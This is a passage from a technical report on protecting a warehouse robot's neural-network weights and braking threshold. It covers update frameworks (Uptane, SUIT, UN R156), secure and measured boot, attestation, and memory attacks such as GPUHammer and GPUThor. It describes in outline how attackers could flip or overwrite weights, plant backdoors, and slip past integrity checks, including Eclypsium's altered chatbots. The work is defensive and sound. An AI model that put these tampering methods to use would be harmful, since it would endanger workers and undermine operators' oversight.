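| Key of the time service | Can make expired records look current, or current ones look expired | Cannot cause a rollback |

If an intruder steals the director's online keys, the carmaker can use its Root keys to replace them. But Uptane recommends considering a workshop visit for every vehicle, partly because of the partial-verification ECUs.

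An intruder with the director's keys is an especially serious threat to thresholds. A carmaker can send a threshold as an ordinary approved file, since Uptane allows updates that contain only data, such as engine parameters. But Uptane also allows "dynamic directions", which are settings that the director sends to a vehicle without the image repository's signature. The intruder could use these to send a threshold of 0.90, even to an ECU that does full verification. Uptane recommends that the image repository also sign these settings for security-critical ECUs, and a braking threshold clearly needs that protection.

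Uptane does not cover installing several files as one step. If the weights are on a vision computer and the threshold is on a separate safety controller, a power failure could leave one on release 7 and the other on release 8. A two-phase commit could prevent this. A coordinating ECU instructs the others to store and check their new files, and signals them to switch only after all of them are ready. An attacker who controls the coordinator could defeat this by sending different instructions to each ECU.

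A vehicle can require approval from a second director, run by the fleet's owner, as well as from the maker's image repository and director. The warehouse could then block a release that contradicts its own risk assessment, and an intruder who had broken into one director could no longer mix files. However, the maker and the owner would have to agree before any vehicle gets an update, and a partial-verification ECU can probably check only one of the two directors.

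*An Empirical Study on the Security of the Uptane Standard* (Visalom, Antoci and colleagues, 2025) evaluates this design by reviewing the standard and its threat model. Despite its title, the paper reports no attacks or measurements. The threat model assumes that an attacker takes over only one of the two repositories, and either the primary ECU or one other ECU. It excludes malware in a file that the carmaker has already approved, so Uptane would deliver an approved detector even if it had been poisoned.

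Visalom and colleagues also found one step for comparing release counters ambiguous, though another part of the standard clarifies it. An earlier penetration test used a reference implementation that is now obsolete. They planned to attack OTA Community Edition, a newer open-source implementation, in later work, so a buyer can't use their study to judge whether any current product is secure.

### SUIT manifests

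The IETF's SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things) working group is developing an update format for smaller devices. In *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates*, Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026) put the installation instructions inside the signed manifest. The maker can then use servers it doesn't trust, because an intruder there can block updates but not alter them.

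The device processes a manifest in this order:

1. It verifies the signature and rejects any sequence number lower than its current one. The number can be the date and time in seconds, which helps when several people issue updates.
2. It checks that the manifest names its vendor and device class. The manifest can also name one particular device.
3. It downloads the files, installs them and compares the result with the digests in the manifest.

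The format addresses the mixed release with "component sets", which are groups of components that must change together. A component can be configuration or data as well as code. A device that supports component sets should check that a single update supplies every member of the set, with its digest. The warehouse maker could put the weights and threshold in one set, and the vehicle would then refuse new weights that came without a threshold.

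Several people can sign the same manifest, and the device can store a list of what each signer may change. For example, the site's key might be valid for changing the top speed but not the weights. Allowing several signatures also lets a maker include a quantum-resistant signature alongside the old one during a transition.

Moran and colleagues allow a device to fall back to the next newest release if the newest one fails. This keeps devices working after a bad update, but it gives an attacker a reason to make a good update fail. A device may reject a release because it crashes or because a download is missing, and an attacker on the network might be able to block the download. A vehicle whose older release has a dangerous flaw should stand still instead of falling back to it.

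*Update Management Extensions for Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) Manifests* (Moran and Takayama, 2026) adds further conditions, including an expiry date and permission from the program running on the device. The warehouse vehicle's program could refuse permission until the vehicle is standing still. Another condition makes a device wait until a second device has a certain version. If the vision computer and the safety controller each wait for the other to reach release 8, neither will update. If only one waits, the two will run different releases for a time, and the vehicle must not move during that time. All these extensions are optional, but a device that doesn't recognise a command must reject the manifest.

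A companion draft on encryption explicitly covers machine learning models and configuration data. Encryption makes it harder to copy weights in transit, which matters because some of the bit-flip attacks described earlier require knowing the weights. But encryption doesn't necessarily protect integrity. With AES-CTR, one of the ciphers in the draft, flipping a bit in the encrypted file flips the same bit in the decrypted file, so the manifest still needs a digest.

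Encryption also affects who can sign. Tschofenig, Housley and colleagues (2025), in *Encrypted Payloads in SUIT Manifests*, explain that the company distributing an update often encrypts it for each device, because the update's author doesn't know who the recipients are. In what they describe as current standard practice, the distributor changes the manifest and signs it again, so an intruder at the distributor could sign anything. They recommend adding a second manifest on top of the author's, so that the distributor has the right to encrypt the contents but not to change them. If an intruder encrypts altered weights, the digest check will fail.

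SUIT isn't finished. IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* shows that in early September 2026 the manifest format and five companion documents, including the one on encryption, were approved but awaiting publication because documents they depend on weren't ready. The manifest format had been in the queue for about a year and a half, and the update-management extensions were still under review. The group had published only an overall architecture, in 2021, and the threat list, in 2022. A maker that adopts SUIT now should record which draft its vehicles follow.

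### Rules for changing a threshold

A threshold update can be only four bytes long and still do as much harm as a new detector. Threshold updates also often take a quicker route than new detectors do. On an unsecured PX4 drone, for example, a single radio message can change a flight parameter. A manufacturer may want a quick route for responding to customers who complain about needless stops, but it should still apply the following rules to thresholds.

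- Every new threshold goes through the same signing path as new weights. The maker issues a complete new release, even if only the threshold has changed. The vehicle already has the weight file and can confirm its digest, so it needs to download only the manifest and the changed settings. A separate route would save little except the time for testing and approval.
- The vehicle checks the range itself, even if the signature is valid. This catches a typing error such as 6.0 for 0.60. If the limits are in the same manifest as the threshold, a dishonest signer can change both, so the start-up-protected program should also contain wider limits that no settings update can alter.
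- A second person approves any change in the less safe direction. If the weights stay the same, that means a higher threshold. With new weights, the approvers have to compare miss rates instead. In the example above, the move from 0.60 to 0.50 looks safer, but with the new weights it leaves the miss rate at 2.3%. Every release with new weights therefore needs both approvals.
- The vehicle installs the change only at standstill. If the detector takes 5 seconds to restart, a vehicle moving at 3 m/s would travel 15 metres without it. The vehicle should confirm that its own wheels have stopped and its brakes are on, because a server's information may be several seconds old.
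- The weights and threshold switch in one step. The vehicle keeps two storage areas, each with room for a complete release. It runs release 7 from one while it downloads release 8 into the other and checks every digest. It then changes a single record that names the area to start from. If the power fails, the vehicle starts with all of release 7 or all of release 8. The threshold has to be inside these areas, because a settings file that both releases share would bring the mixture back.
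- The maker updates a few vehicles first. Uptane recommends testing on reserved vehicles before a general release. They should receive the update by the normal route, since a technician who copies all the files by hand would never see a delivery fault. In a test with 100 people at 3 metres, the correct release 8 would miss about 2 and the mixed version about 16. The drawback is that a slow rollout leaves the other vehicles without an urgent fix for longer.

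The vehicle should raise its stored version counter to 8 only after release 8 has started correctly. If it raised the counter earlier and release 8 failed, it couldn't return to release 7. Until the vehicle raises the counter, an attacker could also force it back to release 7, so the trial period should be short.

In an emergency, the site can lower the top speed to 1 m/s without waiting for a new threshold. This speed is within the permitted range and reduces the stopping distance from 2.25 metres to 0.25 metres.

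### UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156, on software updates, makes some of these practices a legal requirement for road vehicles in countries that apply it. The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted it in June 2020, and it took effect in January 2021. It covers cars, vans, buses, trucks, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates. The European Union applies it, but the United States isn't part of the underlying agreement.

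Under the regulation, an approval authority audits how the manufacturer manages updates and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether the update affects an approved system or the vehicle's safety. It must also protect updates against tampering. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. If installing an update while driving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle during the installation.

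The regulation also introduces an identification number called the RXSWIN, where X is the number of another UN regulation. Regulation 152, for example, covers automatic emergency braking in cars, so the software for that function can have an R152SWIN. For each number, the manufacturer keeps a register of the relevant software versions, with data for checking their integrity. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. A manufacturer that doesn't store these numbers in the vehicle must declare the software versions to the authority instead.

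The definitions in Regulation 156 are broad enough to include both weights and thresholds, although the regulation doesn't mention neural networks. It defines software as consisting of "digital data and instructions", and an update can include a change to configuration parameters. If a carmaker sends out new weights or a new threshold for emergency braking, it has to assess the effect on the car's approval. The rules don't specifically require it to test weights and thresholds together or to bind them in one manifest.

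An RXSWIN is much less precise than a digest. The manufacturer has to change it only if a modification leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars with the same number can therefore have different thresholds, if the manufacturer decided that the difference didn't affect the approval. Someone who secretly rewrites the weights can also leave the number unchanged. The integrity data in the register could expose the change, but the regulation allows this data to be checksums, which an attacker can match.

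It is less clear whether the regulation covers a threshold that a technician changes through a service menu, or a value that the car adjusts while driving, because neither arrives in an update package. The regulation doesn't cover the warehouse vehicle, which isn't a road vehicle, so the site would have to write any such requirements into its contract with the maker.

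## Checking values at start-up and proving them to others

Someone with access to a vehicle's storage could change the values in an approved release after it is installed. The vehicle therefore has to check the release at every start, beginning from the root of trust.

### The chain from fixed code to loaded weights

Start-up works as a chain in which each stage checks the next one before handing over to it. On the warehouse vehicle, a complete chain would look like this:

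1. Fixed code inside the chip, the root of trust, checks the signature on the bootloader, a small program that starts the operating system.
2. The bootloader checks the signature on the kernel, the core of the operating system.
3. The kernel opens the system partition, a read-only area of storage that contains the vehicle's programs, and checks each block of it whenever a program reads that block.
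4. The loader, one of those programs, checks the manifest's signatures and release number. The public keys for this are on the system partition too.
5. The loader reads the weights, thresholds and settings into memory, computes their digests and compares them with the manifest.

Engineers call the first two steps authenticated boot, or secure boot. If the chain has a gap, the checks after it give little protection. For instance, an attacker can replace a loader kept on unchecked storage with one that accepts any weights.

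Many robots use NVIDIA's Jetson computers. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* explains that fixed code in the Jetson chip authenticates the bootloader with keys set in fuses, which are bits that the maker can change from 0 to 1 but never back. On the Jetson Thor, the fuses hold one digest that covers up to 16 public keys, so the maker has to generate every key it may need before it burns the fuses. It can later revoke any of the first 15. The Thor accepts RSA and elliptic-curve keys but does not yet support XMSS, a quantum-resistant method, which is a drawback for a vehicle that may stay in service for fifteen years.

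The fuses protect only the first step. From the bootloader onwards, Jetson computers use a separate set of keys, which the maker must also set up. Some hardware can't extend the chain to the operating system. Kralibur asked how to do this in the NVIDIA forum thread *Jetson Nano Secure Boot* and was told that the Jetson Nano supports secure boot for the bootloader only.

### Parameter files outside the chain

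A product with secure boot may not check its thresholds and weights at start-up. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* defines the protected material as all the code and data that belong to the Android version being started, which excludes a detector that an app downloads later. Designers of robot software often make the same division, putting programs on the read-only system partition and anything that changes more often on a writable data partition.

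| Values in the warehouse vehicle | Likely location | Do steps 1 to 3 cover them? |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation constants written into a program | System partition | Yes |
| Compiled network and weights | Data partition, so that the maker can update them separately | No |
| "Person" threshold | Settings file on the data partition | No |
| Top speed chosen by the site | Settings file on the data partition | No |
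| Start-up options for the kernel | Bootloader's stored settings | Often not |
| Frame rate in use | Camera chip | No |

For most of these values, only steps 4 and 5 provide protection, and the maker has to build those steps itself. After sending the camera its approved settings, the loader also has to run the read-back check described earlier.

Changes to the kernel's start-up options can undermine the protection of even the system partition. *Android Verified Boot 2.0*, from the documentation for the widely used bootloader U-Boot, puts the integrity of the bootloader and its stored settings "out of scope". Those settings may include the reference value that the kernel uses to check the system partition. If they do, an attacker who can edit them could alter the partition and supply a matching value.

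### Three ways to hash a file

If the vehicle's processor can hash 250 megabytes per second, checking the detector's 25 megabytes takes 0.1 seconds, which nobody would notice at the start of a shift. A 2-gigabyte model, such as one that follows spoken instructions, takes 8 seconds. That delay may be acceptable once a day, but not if the program restarts several times during a shift.

The vehicle must also read the file from storage. At 100 megabytes per second, reading takes 0.25 seconds for the detector and 20 seconds for the larger model. The loader can save time by hashing each part while the next one arrives. One megabyte takes 10 milliseconds to read and 4 to hash, so the loader finishes hashing only 4 milliseconds after the last megabyte arrives. It must not let the detector use any weights until it has compared the final digest.

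A hash tree lets the kernel check one part of a file without reading the rest. The detector's weight file fills 6,104 blocks of 4,096 bytes each. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes, so 128 digests fit in a block, and the digests of all 6,104 blocks fit in 48 more. The digests of those 48 fit in a single block, and the digest of that block is the root hash. To check one block of weights, the kernel hashes that block and the two above it in the tree and compares the result with the root hash. This takes about 0.05 milliseconds. The tree adds about 200 kilobytes to the 25-megabyte weight file.

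| Method | Time for 25 MB | Time for 2 GB | When the vehicle discovers a bad block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole file, then hash it | 0.35 s | 28 s | Before it uses any weights |
| Hash while reading | 0.25 s | 20 s | Before it uses any weights |
| Hash tree | Similar for the whole file, but the first block is ready almost at once | Similar for the whole file, but the first block is ready almost at once | When a program reads that block, perhaps while driving |

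The hash tree saves the most time when a program reads only a small part of a file. A detector usually needs all its weights for the first image, so the saving is small.

Linux has two kinds of hash tree, and one of them, dm-verity, covers a whole read-only partition and suits step 3. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity*, the protection depends entirely on the root hash, which has to come from a trusted source, such as a signed file. The maker also has to choose what happens when a block fails its check. By default the read fails, but the kernel can also restart the system, halt it, or log the error and carry on with the bad data. Logging the error leaves some evidence of tampering but doesn't stop the vehicle from using altered numbers.

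Restarting after a failed check can be just as unsuitable. Android restarts a phone immediately if dm-verity finds an error, then shows a warning and returns errors for bad blocks until somebody installs a new version. A warehouse vehicle that restarted at 3 metres per second would be driving without a detector, so it should read and check everything it needs before it moves.

The other kind, fs-verity, covers individual files on an otherwise writable partition, so it suits a detector that the maker updates separately. According to Debian's *fsverity.rst*, the kernel makes the file read-only, builds the tree and from then on checks every block it reads from storage. The loader can get the file's digest almost instantly, whatever the size of the file. This digest differs from an ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same file, so the manifest has to list the fs-verity digest.

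On its own, fs-verity protects only against accidental damage. Nobody can write to a protected file, but an attacker can delete it and put another protected file with the same name in its place. The loader has to compare the file's digest with the signed manifest to detect the swap.

### The gap between check and use

Suppose the loader hashes the weight file, finds it correct and closes it. One second later, the detector program opens a file with the same name and loads the weights. Hostile software on the same computer could replace the file in that second, and the detector would then run on unchecked weights.

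To close this gap, the loader should read the file once into memory that other programs can't write to, hash that copy, and give the same copy to the detector. Android does this with small partitions, which it loads completely into memory before hashing. Thresholds need the same treatment, because if the loader hashes the settings file and the safety program then reopens it to look up the "person" threshold, an attacker could change 0.60 to 0.90 between the two steps.

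A start-up check can miss later tampering if a program maps its weight file into memory instead of copying it, as many programs do with large files. The kernel then fetches each part of the file from storage when the program first needs it. If memory runs short, the kernel may discard a part and fetch it again hours later, by which time an attacker may have changed the file. With fs-verity, the kernel checks each part every time it fetches it. dm-verity normally does the same, but its `check_at_most_once` option saves time by checking each block only on the first read. With this option, the kernel detects changes made while the vehicle was off, but may miss changes made while it is running.

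If the detector runs on a separate accelerator with its own memory, the software may rearrange the weights when copying them there, and the copy then no longer matches the file's digest. The maker can avoid this by storing the weights in their final arrangement, or can list a second digest in the manifest for the rearranged copy. Either way, the loader should hash the last copy it can read. This also helps against hardware faults, because *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) found that faults during loading can corrupt the weights in memory while the stored file still passes its check.

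Changes to the weights after loading need repeated checks, which the next section covers.

### Measured boot and attestation

The steps described so far all take place inside the vehicle. A fleet operator may also want evidence that each vehicle has loaded the approved release, without having to trust an unverified report from the vehicle. Measured boot collects this evidence, and attestation sends it to the operator.

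In authenticated boot, each stage refuses to start a program with a bad signature. In measured boot, each stage records the digest of the next program before starting it, whether or not the program is approved. The record goes into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is either a separate security chip or a protected program on the main one. The TPM has registers that software can't set directly. Software can only extend them:

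new value = SHA-256(old value, digest of the next program)

The register starts at a fixed value when the vehicle is switched on. If an attacker has altered the bootloader, the fixed code records the altered version's digest before the bootloader runs. The altered bootloader can extend the register further but can't return it to the approved value, because that would require finding data that produce a chosen digest.

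An attestation then takes four steps:

1. The fleet server sends the vehicle a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
2. The TPM signs the challenge and its register values with a key that belongs to this vehicle alone.
3. The vehicle returns the signed report, along with a log of everything it measured.
4. The server checks the signature and the challenge, recalculates the registers from the log, and compares each entry in the log with its list of approved digests.

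The challenge prevents the vehicle from sending a genuine but outdated report. The log is needed because a register holds a single number that changes if anything changes, so it can't show what changed. For example, sites may have chosen different top speeds, and the server needs to check that two vehicles differ only in that setting.

The server also has to verify that the key belongs to a real TPM in a particular vehicle. A separate TPM chip comes with a certificate from its manufacturer, but a firmware TPM does not. NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* describes how the maker of a Jetson-based device has to create a certificate for each unit and install it during production. Without one, someone could pass off a program on any computer as the vehicle's TPM.

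Measured boot can miss parameters as easily as authenticated boot can. NVIDIA's *Device-Side Operations* provides a tool that calculates the approved value of the first register from start-up images, such as the bootloader and the protected operating system, but not from a model or settings file. For later stages of start-up, the engineer reads the expected values from the log. A maker who followed only these instructions could have a vehicle that passes attestation with its "person" threshold set to 0.90. The vehicle's loader should therefore extend another register with the digests of the manifest and the site's settings file, and the server should require both.

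An attacker with physical access can defeat this arrangement by extracting the key. Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023) announces a talk by researchers who gained full control of Tesla's Autopilot computer by disturbing its supply voltage, and extracted a key that identified the computer to Tesla. If someone extracted a warehouse vehicle's attestation key this way, any computer with that key could sign perfect reports in the vehicle's name.

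### AttestLLM: checking a few layers at a time

Large models are difficult to check inside a protected area of memory because they may not fit. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead checks a few layers at a time. The method is meant to let a device's manufacturer prevent resellers from replacing the device's language model.

Before delivery, the manufacturer adjusts each layer slightly so that it carries a watermark, a hidden pattern of about 20 bits. Reading the pattern requires feeding secret inputs into the layer and decoding the output with a secret key. After every 100 tokens (pieces of words) the model produces, a protected program on the device picks a few layers at random, copies them into protected memory and tests their watermarks. If any bit is wrong, the program blocks the model and resets the device.

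Zhang and colleagues tested six language models with 1 to 15 billion parameters on a board with an Arm processor. The checks made the models 8.3% to 9.3% slower on average and used 7.0% to 7.3% more energy. Running the whole model in protected memory would have added 473% to 626% to their running time. The watermarks barely affected the quality of the models' text.

Random sampling can miss a change. If an attacker has altered 4 of a model's 36 layers and each round tests 4 layers, the chance of evading one round is 61%. After ten rounds, or about 1,000 tokens, it falls to 0.7%. An attacker who alters only one layer, as the one-bit backdoors described earlier do, would by the same calculation evade one round 89% of the time and ten rounds 31% of the time.

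Such a small change might also leave the watermark intact. In the experiments, the altered layers had been retrained, which changes many weights at once. A digest of each layer would reveal even a single flipped bit, but Zhang and colleagues don't compare their method with one. They also assume that the operating system is trustworthy, so AttestLLM doesn't address hostile software that has taken it over. Digests are the better choice for the warehouse vehicle, because its maker knows every approved byte. A watermark may be more useful to someone who wants to recognise a model after legitimate changes.

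### VECODI: proof that a result came from the approved model

Attestation shows what a device has loaded, but not how it produced a result. Malware could leave the approved detector in place and send the brakes a false signal that nobody is there. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) makes a small device produce a signed proof for each result.

Their design uses TrustZone-M, a feature of cheap Arm processors that separates a small secure area from ordinary software. Putting the neural network in the secure area would use up scarce memory, and a flaw in the network's code could expose the keys stored there. In VECODI the network stays in ordinary memory, and the secure area controls access to it:

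1. The secure area compares the code and model with the approved digest and locks the memory they occupy, so that ordinary software can't change them.
2. When a request arrives, it checks the requester's signature and a counter that prevents anyone from reusing an old request.
3. It turns off interrupts, so that no other program can take over the processor, then unlocks the memory and runs the code. The code reads the sensor itself and passes the data to the network.
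4. It locks the memory again and signs the result, together with the counter and the identity of the code and model.

This largely closes the gap between check and use, because ordinary software cannot change the model between the check and the result. However, the paper's pseudocode does the comparison just before it locks the memory. An implementer should lock the memory first, in case something else on the chip can write to it between the two steps.

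Kiri and colleagues tested VECODI on a development board with a 76-kilobyte image-recognition network. Each run took 1,161.76 milliseconds, only 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) longer than without the protection. That figure leaves out the signature, which takes another 230 milliseconds. They argue that any system with signed results would have this delay, which is fair, but a buyer should expect runs to take about 20% longer than on an unprotected device. Setting up the protected memory takes another 77 milliseconds, usually once per session. The secure area needs only 1,523 lines of code, compared with 34,865 if it also contained the network.

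The warehouse vehicle couldn't use this board for its detector, whose weights are more than 300 times larger than the test network and which must process each frame within 100 milliseconds. The design also turns off interrupts for a whole run, so the processor couldn't respond to an emergency stop for 1.16 seconds, in which the vehicle travels 3.5 metres. The design is better suited to a slow sensor, such as one that reports once a minute whether a gate is clear. A vehicle using it would need a separate processor for the brakes.

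VECODI assumes that the device has secure boot and that the code in the secure area has no flaws. It excludes physical attacks, and it relies on the model's provider to write code that reads the sensor correctly. A detector that already had a backdoor when the maker approved it would still have a valid signature and produce valid proofs.

### Repeating the calculation exactly

A third way to check a result is to recalculate it and compare. This works well only if the same inputs always give exactly the same bits, which many processors don't guarantee. In *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested this on a Hailo-8L, a low-cost neural network accelerator, attached to a Raspberry Pi 5.

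Their device checks embeddings rather than weights. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a network computes from passages of text to represent their meaning, and the device uses them to search a collection of texts. A publisher supplies the passages and embeddings in a signed package. The signature shows who made the embeddings, but not that they match the text, so a dishonest publisher could make the search return the wrong passages. The device can detect this by recomputing the embeddings.

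Recomputing 8 passages per second on the accelerator slowed a language model on the same device by 1.3%. When the main processor did both jobs, the slowdown was 23% to 31%. Recomputing all 1,745 passages took 3.4 seconds on the accelerator and 72.9 seconds on the main processor. At full speed, recomputing on the accelerator slowed the language model by 36%.

The Hailo-8L accelerator gave identical bits when Feretzakis and Papaspyridis repeated the calculation, changed how many passages it processed at once, or restarted the program. But they tested only one chip, so it is unknown whether a second Hailo-8L would give the same bits. Until someone shows that it would, a device can safely compare its results only with a reference it produced itself.

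A check that accepts small differences can miss tampering. The accelerator calculates with 8-bit numbers, so its embeddings differ from those that a publisher computes with 32-bit numbers. To accept honest embeddings, the check would have to tolerate an angle of about 38 degrees between the two versions. Within that tolerance, an attacker who controlled the embeddings could push the right passage out of first place for practically every query in the tests. In a separate experiment with another embedding network and the same tolerance, the language model's correct answers fell from 75% to 35%.

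Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend comparing exact bits and never allowing a tolerance. The signed manifest should specify everything that affects the bits, including the compiled network, the accelerator model, its software and firmware versions, and the output format. Somebody should investigate a mismatch in the bits if these details agree with the device's; otherwise, the mismatch doesn't show whether tampering occurred.

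The warehouse vehicle could use exact recomputation when its loader can't read the accelerator's memory. After loading the weights, it would run a stored test picture through the detector and compare the raw output with the output recorded for the release. A mismatch would show that something had changed, but a match would be weaker evidence than a matching digest, because an altered weight may not affect the output for that picture.

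## Catching changes in memory while the system runs

The start-up check shows that the warehouse vehicle loaded the approved release. The vehicle then uses copies of the release's parameters and thresholds in working memory for hours as it drives. If something changes a copy during the shift, the stored file is still correct, and the next start-up check will pass.

### How a loaded value can change

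The simplest way for a model's weights to change in memory is for another program to overwrite them. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which a malicious Python module did this to a model in a graphics card's memory. A module loaded by the detector's own program usually has permission to write there, so the attack needs no hardware flaw. Stojaczyk and Tinoco argue that security tools built for the main processor miss such attacks. Their company, Stealthium, sells a sensor that traces each task on the graphics card back to the Python code that started it.

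Other components can write to memory too. Cameras, network cards and accelerators often use direct memory access (DMA), which lets them read and write working memory without involving the main processor. A component with malicious firmware could overwrite the weights this way. An IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits each component to certain areas of memory, can prevent this, but only if the maker turns it on and sets narrow limits.

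Rowhammer changes a value without writing to it. Working memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge, in cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. If a program repeatedly accesses one row, the neighbouring rows leak faster, and some of their bits may flip before the next refresh. Rules about who may write to the weights don't prevent this, because the attacker accesses only their own data.

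### Eclypsium's demonstration

On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium, a hardware and firmware security company, published a demonstration of such changes. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) names NVIDIA as a partner in the work. 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that the researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In a second case, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

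*Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes the report's explanation that any component with enough privileges can change the loaded weights after the normal checks have finished. According to Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026), the easiest target is the host computer, with its operating system and graphics drivers. Attackers can also get in through firmware and management processors.

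何 reports that NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about these scenarios and that strong memory access protection blocks them. This doesn't really contradict the demonstration, because memory protection stops the programs and components it restricts, whereas Eclypsium assumes an attacker who controls something privileged. On many computers, that includes the software that sets up the protection.

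The demonstration used chatbots, but a vehicle's computer also has an operating system, drivers and components with their own firmware. An attacker who controlled one of them could probably make the same kind of change to a detector.

### GPUHammer

An attacker can use Rowhammer without privileged access. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. They could flip only eight bits in the four sections of memory they tested, but flipping one was enough to cut an image-recognition network's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Accuracy fell below 1% in all five networks they attacked.

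The networks stored their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, and the attack flipped the top bit of the exponent. That flip turns a weight of 0.01 into about 655, which outweighs everything else the layer adds up. The warehouse detector's 8-bit weights have no exponent, but its scales and biases might.

The attacker needed to run an ordinary program, without administrator rights, on the same card as the network. The card's error correction was off. Lin and colleagues note that cloud providers such as Amazon and Google let customers turn error correction off, which saves memory and time.

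### What error-correcting memory corrects, detects and misses

Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits with each group of data. The A6000 stores one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes. When the card reads a group, it recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones.

A single flipped bit produces a pattern of mismatches that identifies the bit, so the card can flip it back. Two flips produce a pattern that matches no single bit, so the card can detect the error but can't repair it. Three flips can produce the same pattern as a single flip of a different bit, in which case the card changes that fourth bit, which was correct, and continues running.

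| Flips in one 16-byte group | What the card does | What happens to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| One | Repairs the bit and adds one to a counter of corrected errors | Detector runs on the approved weights |
| Two | Reports an error, then stops all its programs about 10 milliseconds later | Loses its detector until the card restarts |
| Three | Can change a fourth bit and count the error as corrected | Detector may run on altered weights without an alarm |

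Error correction takes up 6.25% of the A6000's memory and can slow neural networks by up to 10%. It would have repaired every flip in GPUHammer, because no two fell in the same group.

Error-correcting memory does not protect against tampering through ordinary writes. If hostile software changes the "person" threshold from 0.60 to 0.90, the memory calculates new check bits for 0.90, and every later read passes the check. The same is true of a write by direct memory access (DMA).

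### GPUThor

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised turning on error correction. A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presented a much stronger attack. With error correction off, it flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), compared with 16 for GPUHammer. The new attack flipped two bits in each of 387 16-byte groups and three bits in each of two others.

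The researchers could test error correction only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that owned the other three cards didn't allow it. In four sections of the A6000's memory, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, about one per hour, and one that it repaired wrongly. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the attack took over the host computer on all four cards with error correction on, but the paper shows this only for the A6000. The bit flips on the other cards suggest those cards would be vulnerable too.

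Lin and colleagues used Rowhammer to flip bits in the tables that control which memory a program may use, which gave an ordinary program full control of the host. With error correction on, preparation took four days and the attack itself took less than two minutes. This takeover is more serious than the bit flips themselves, because an attacker with full control can write any weight or threshold directly, without Rowhammer.

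The 10 milliseconds between an error and the shutdown were also enough for a takeover if the host's IOMMU was off. According to the paper, the IOMMU is commonly off on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. The wrongly repaired error allowed a takeover even with the IOMMU on.

Even errors that the card detects are a problem on a vehicle. The vehicle travels only 3 centimetres in 10 milliseconds, but after that it has no detector, so it must stop whenever scores stop arriving. An attacker who can cause one such error an hour could stop the vehicle every hour.

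NVIDIA wrote in a July 2025 notice that the GPUHammer researchers had shown that error correction mitigates the Rowhammer problem (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). In August 2026, according to The Next Web, NVIDIA advised using error correction together with the IOMMU, monitoring error counts and restricting untrusted programs.

Monitoring the card's count of corrected errors could help reveal tampering. The card counts a wrongly repaired error as corrected, so even silent corruption raises the count. The vehicle could compare all its weights with their digests whenever the count rises. But reading the counter with NVIDIA's standard tool takes 178 milliseconds, or almost two camera frames, and Lin and colleagues found that the counter mostly stops counting after a few thousand errors. A real fix requires stronger error correction or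 better defences inside the memory chips, and neither can be added to a card already in use.

### How far the results apply to vehicle computers

Both experiments used workstation graphics cards with GDDR6 memory. Some large robots and experimental cars carry such cards. Neither experiment tested embedded boards such as NVIDIA's Jetson series, which usually have low-power LPDDR memory that the main and graphics processors share.

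GPUThor caused no flips on the cards Lin and colleagues tested with HBM or GDDR6X memory, or on newer cards with GDDR6. In the GPUHammer experiments, even an RTX 3080, which has similar memory to the A6000, showed no flips. Lin and colleagues suggest the memory's manufacturer, the individual chip or its temperature as possible reasons. A maker therefore can't assume that a result for one board applies to another, or that a result from a cool laboratory applies in a hot warehouse.

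But LPDDR memory isn't immune. Lin and colleagues point out that an earlier attack flipped bits in it using the graphics processor built into an Arm chip. They also cite laboratory tests in which it took 4,800 accesses to a row to flip a bit in LPDDR4, compared with about 10,000 in DDR4 and 139,000 in the older DDR3. The A6000 needed about 12,000. These figures measure how easily the memory cells flip, but a chip's built-in defences can make an attack much harder.

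The attacker also has to run a program on the vehicle. A maker that installs only its own software and keeps the operator link secure gives an outsider little opportunity to do this. The risk is greater if the vehicle runs logging tools or apps from other suppliers, especially if they can use the graphics processor. Running these tools and apps on a separate computer removes the shared memory that Rowhammer requires.

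### Encrypted memory can accept altered weights

Some processors encrypt everything they write to memory, so someone who reads the memory chips learns nothing useful. But encryption alone doesn't reveal a change. If a bit of the encrypted data flips, the processor still decrypts the altered data and uses it.

Flipping one bit of a weight encrypted with AES-CTR flips only the same bit of the decrypted weight, as described earlier. XTS encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, and one flipped bit scrambles the whole block, so sixteen of the detector's 8-bit weights would take on random values.

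XTS therefore makes precise attacks much harder. An attacker could hardly plant a one-bit backdoor like the one described earlier, because the flip would also scramble the neighbouring weights. But the scrambling may help an attacker who only wants to ruin the detector, particularly in a block that holds scales or biases.

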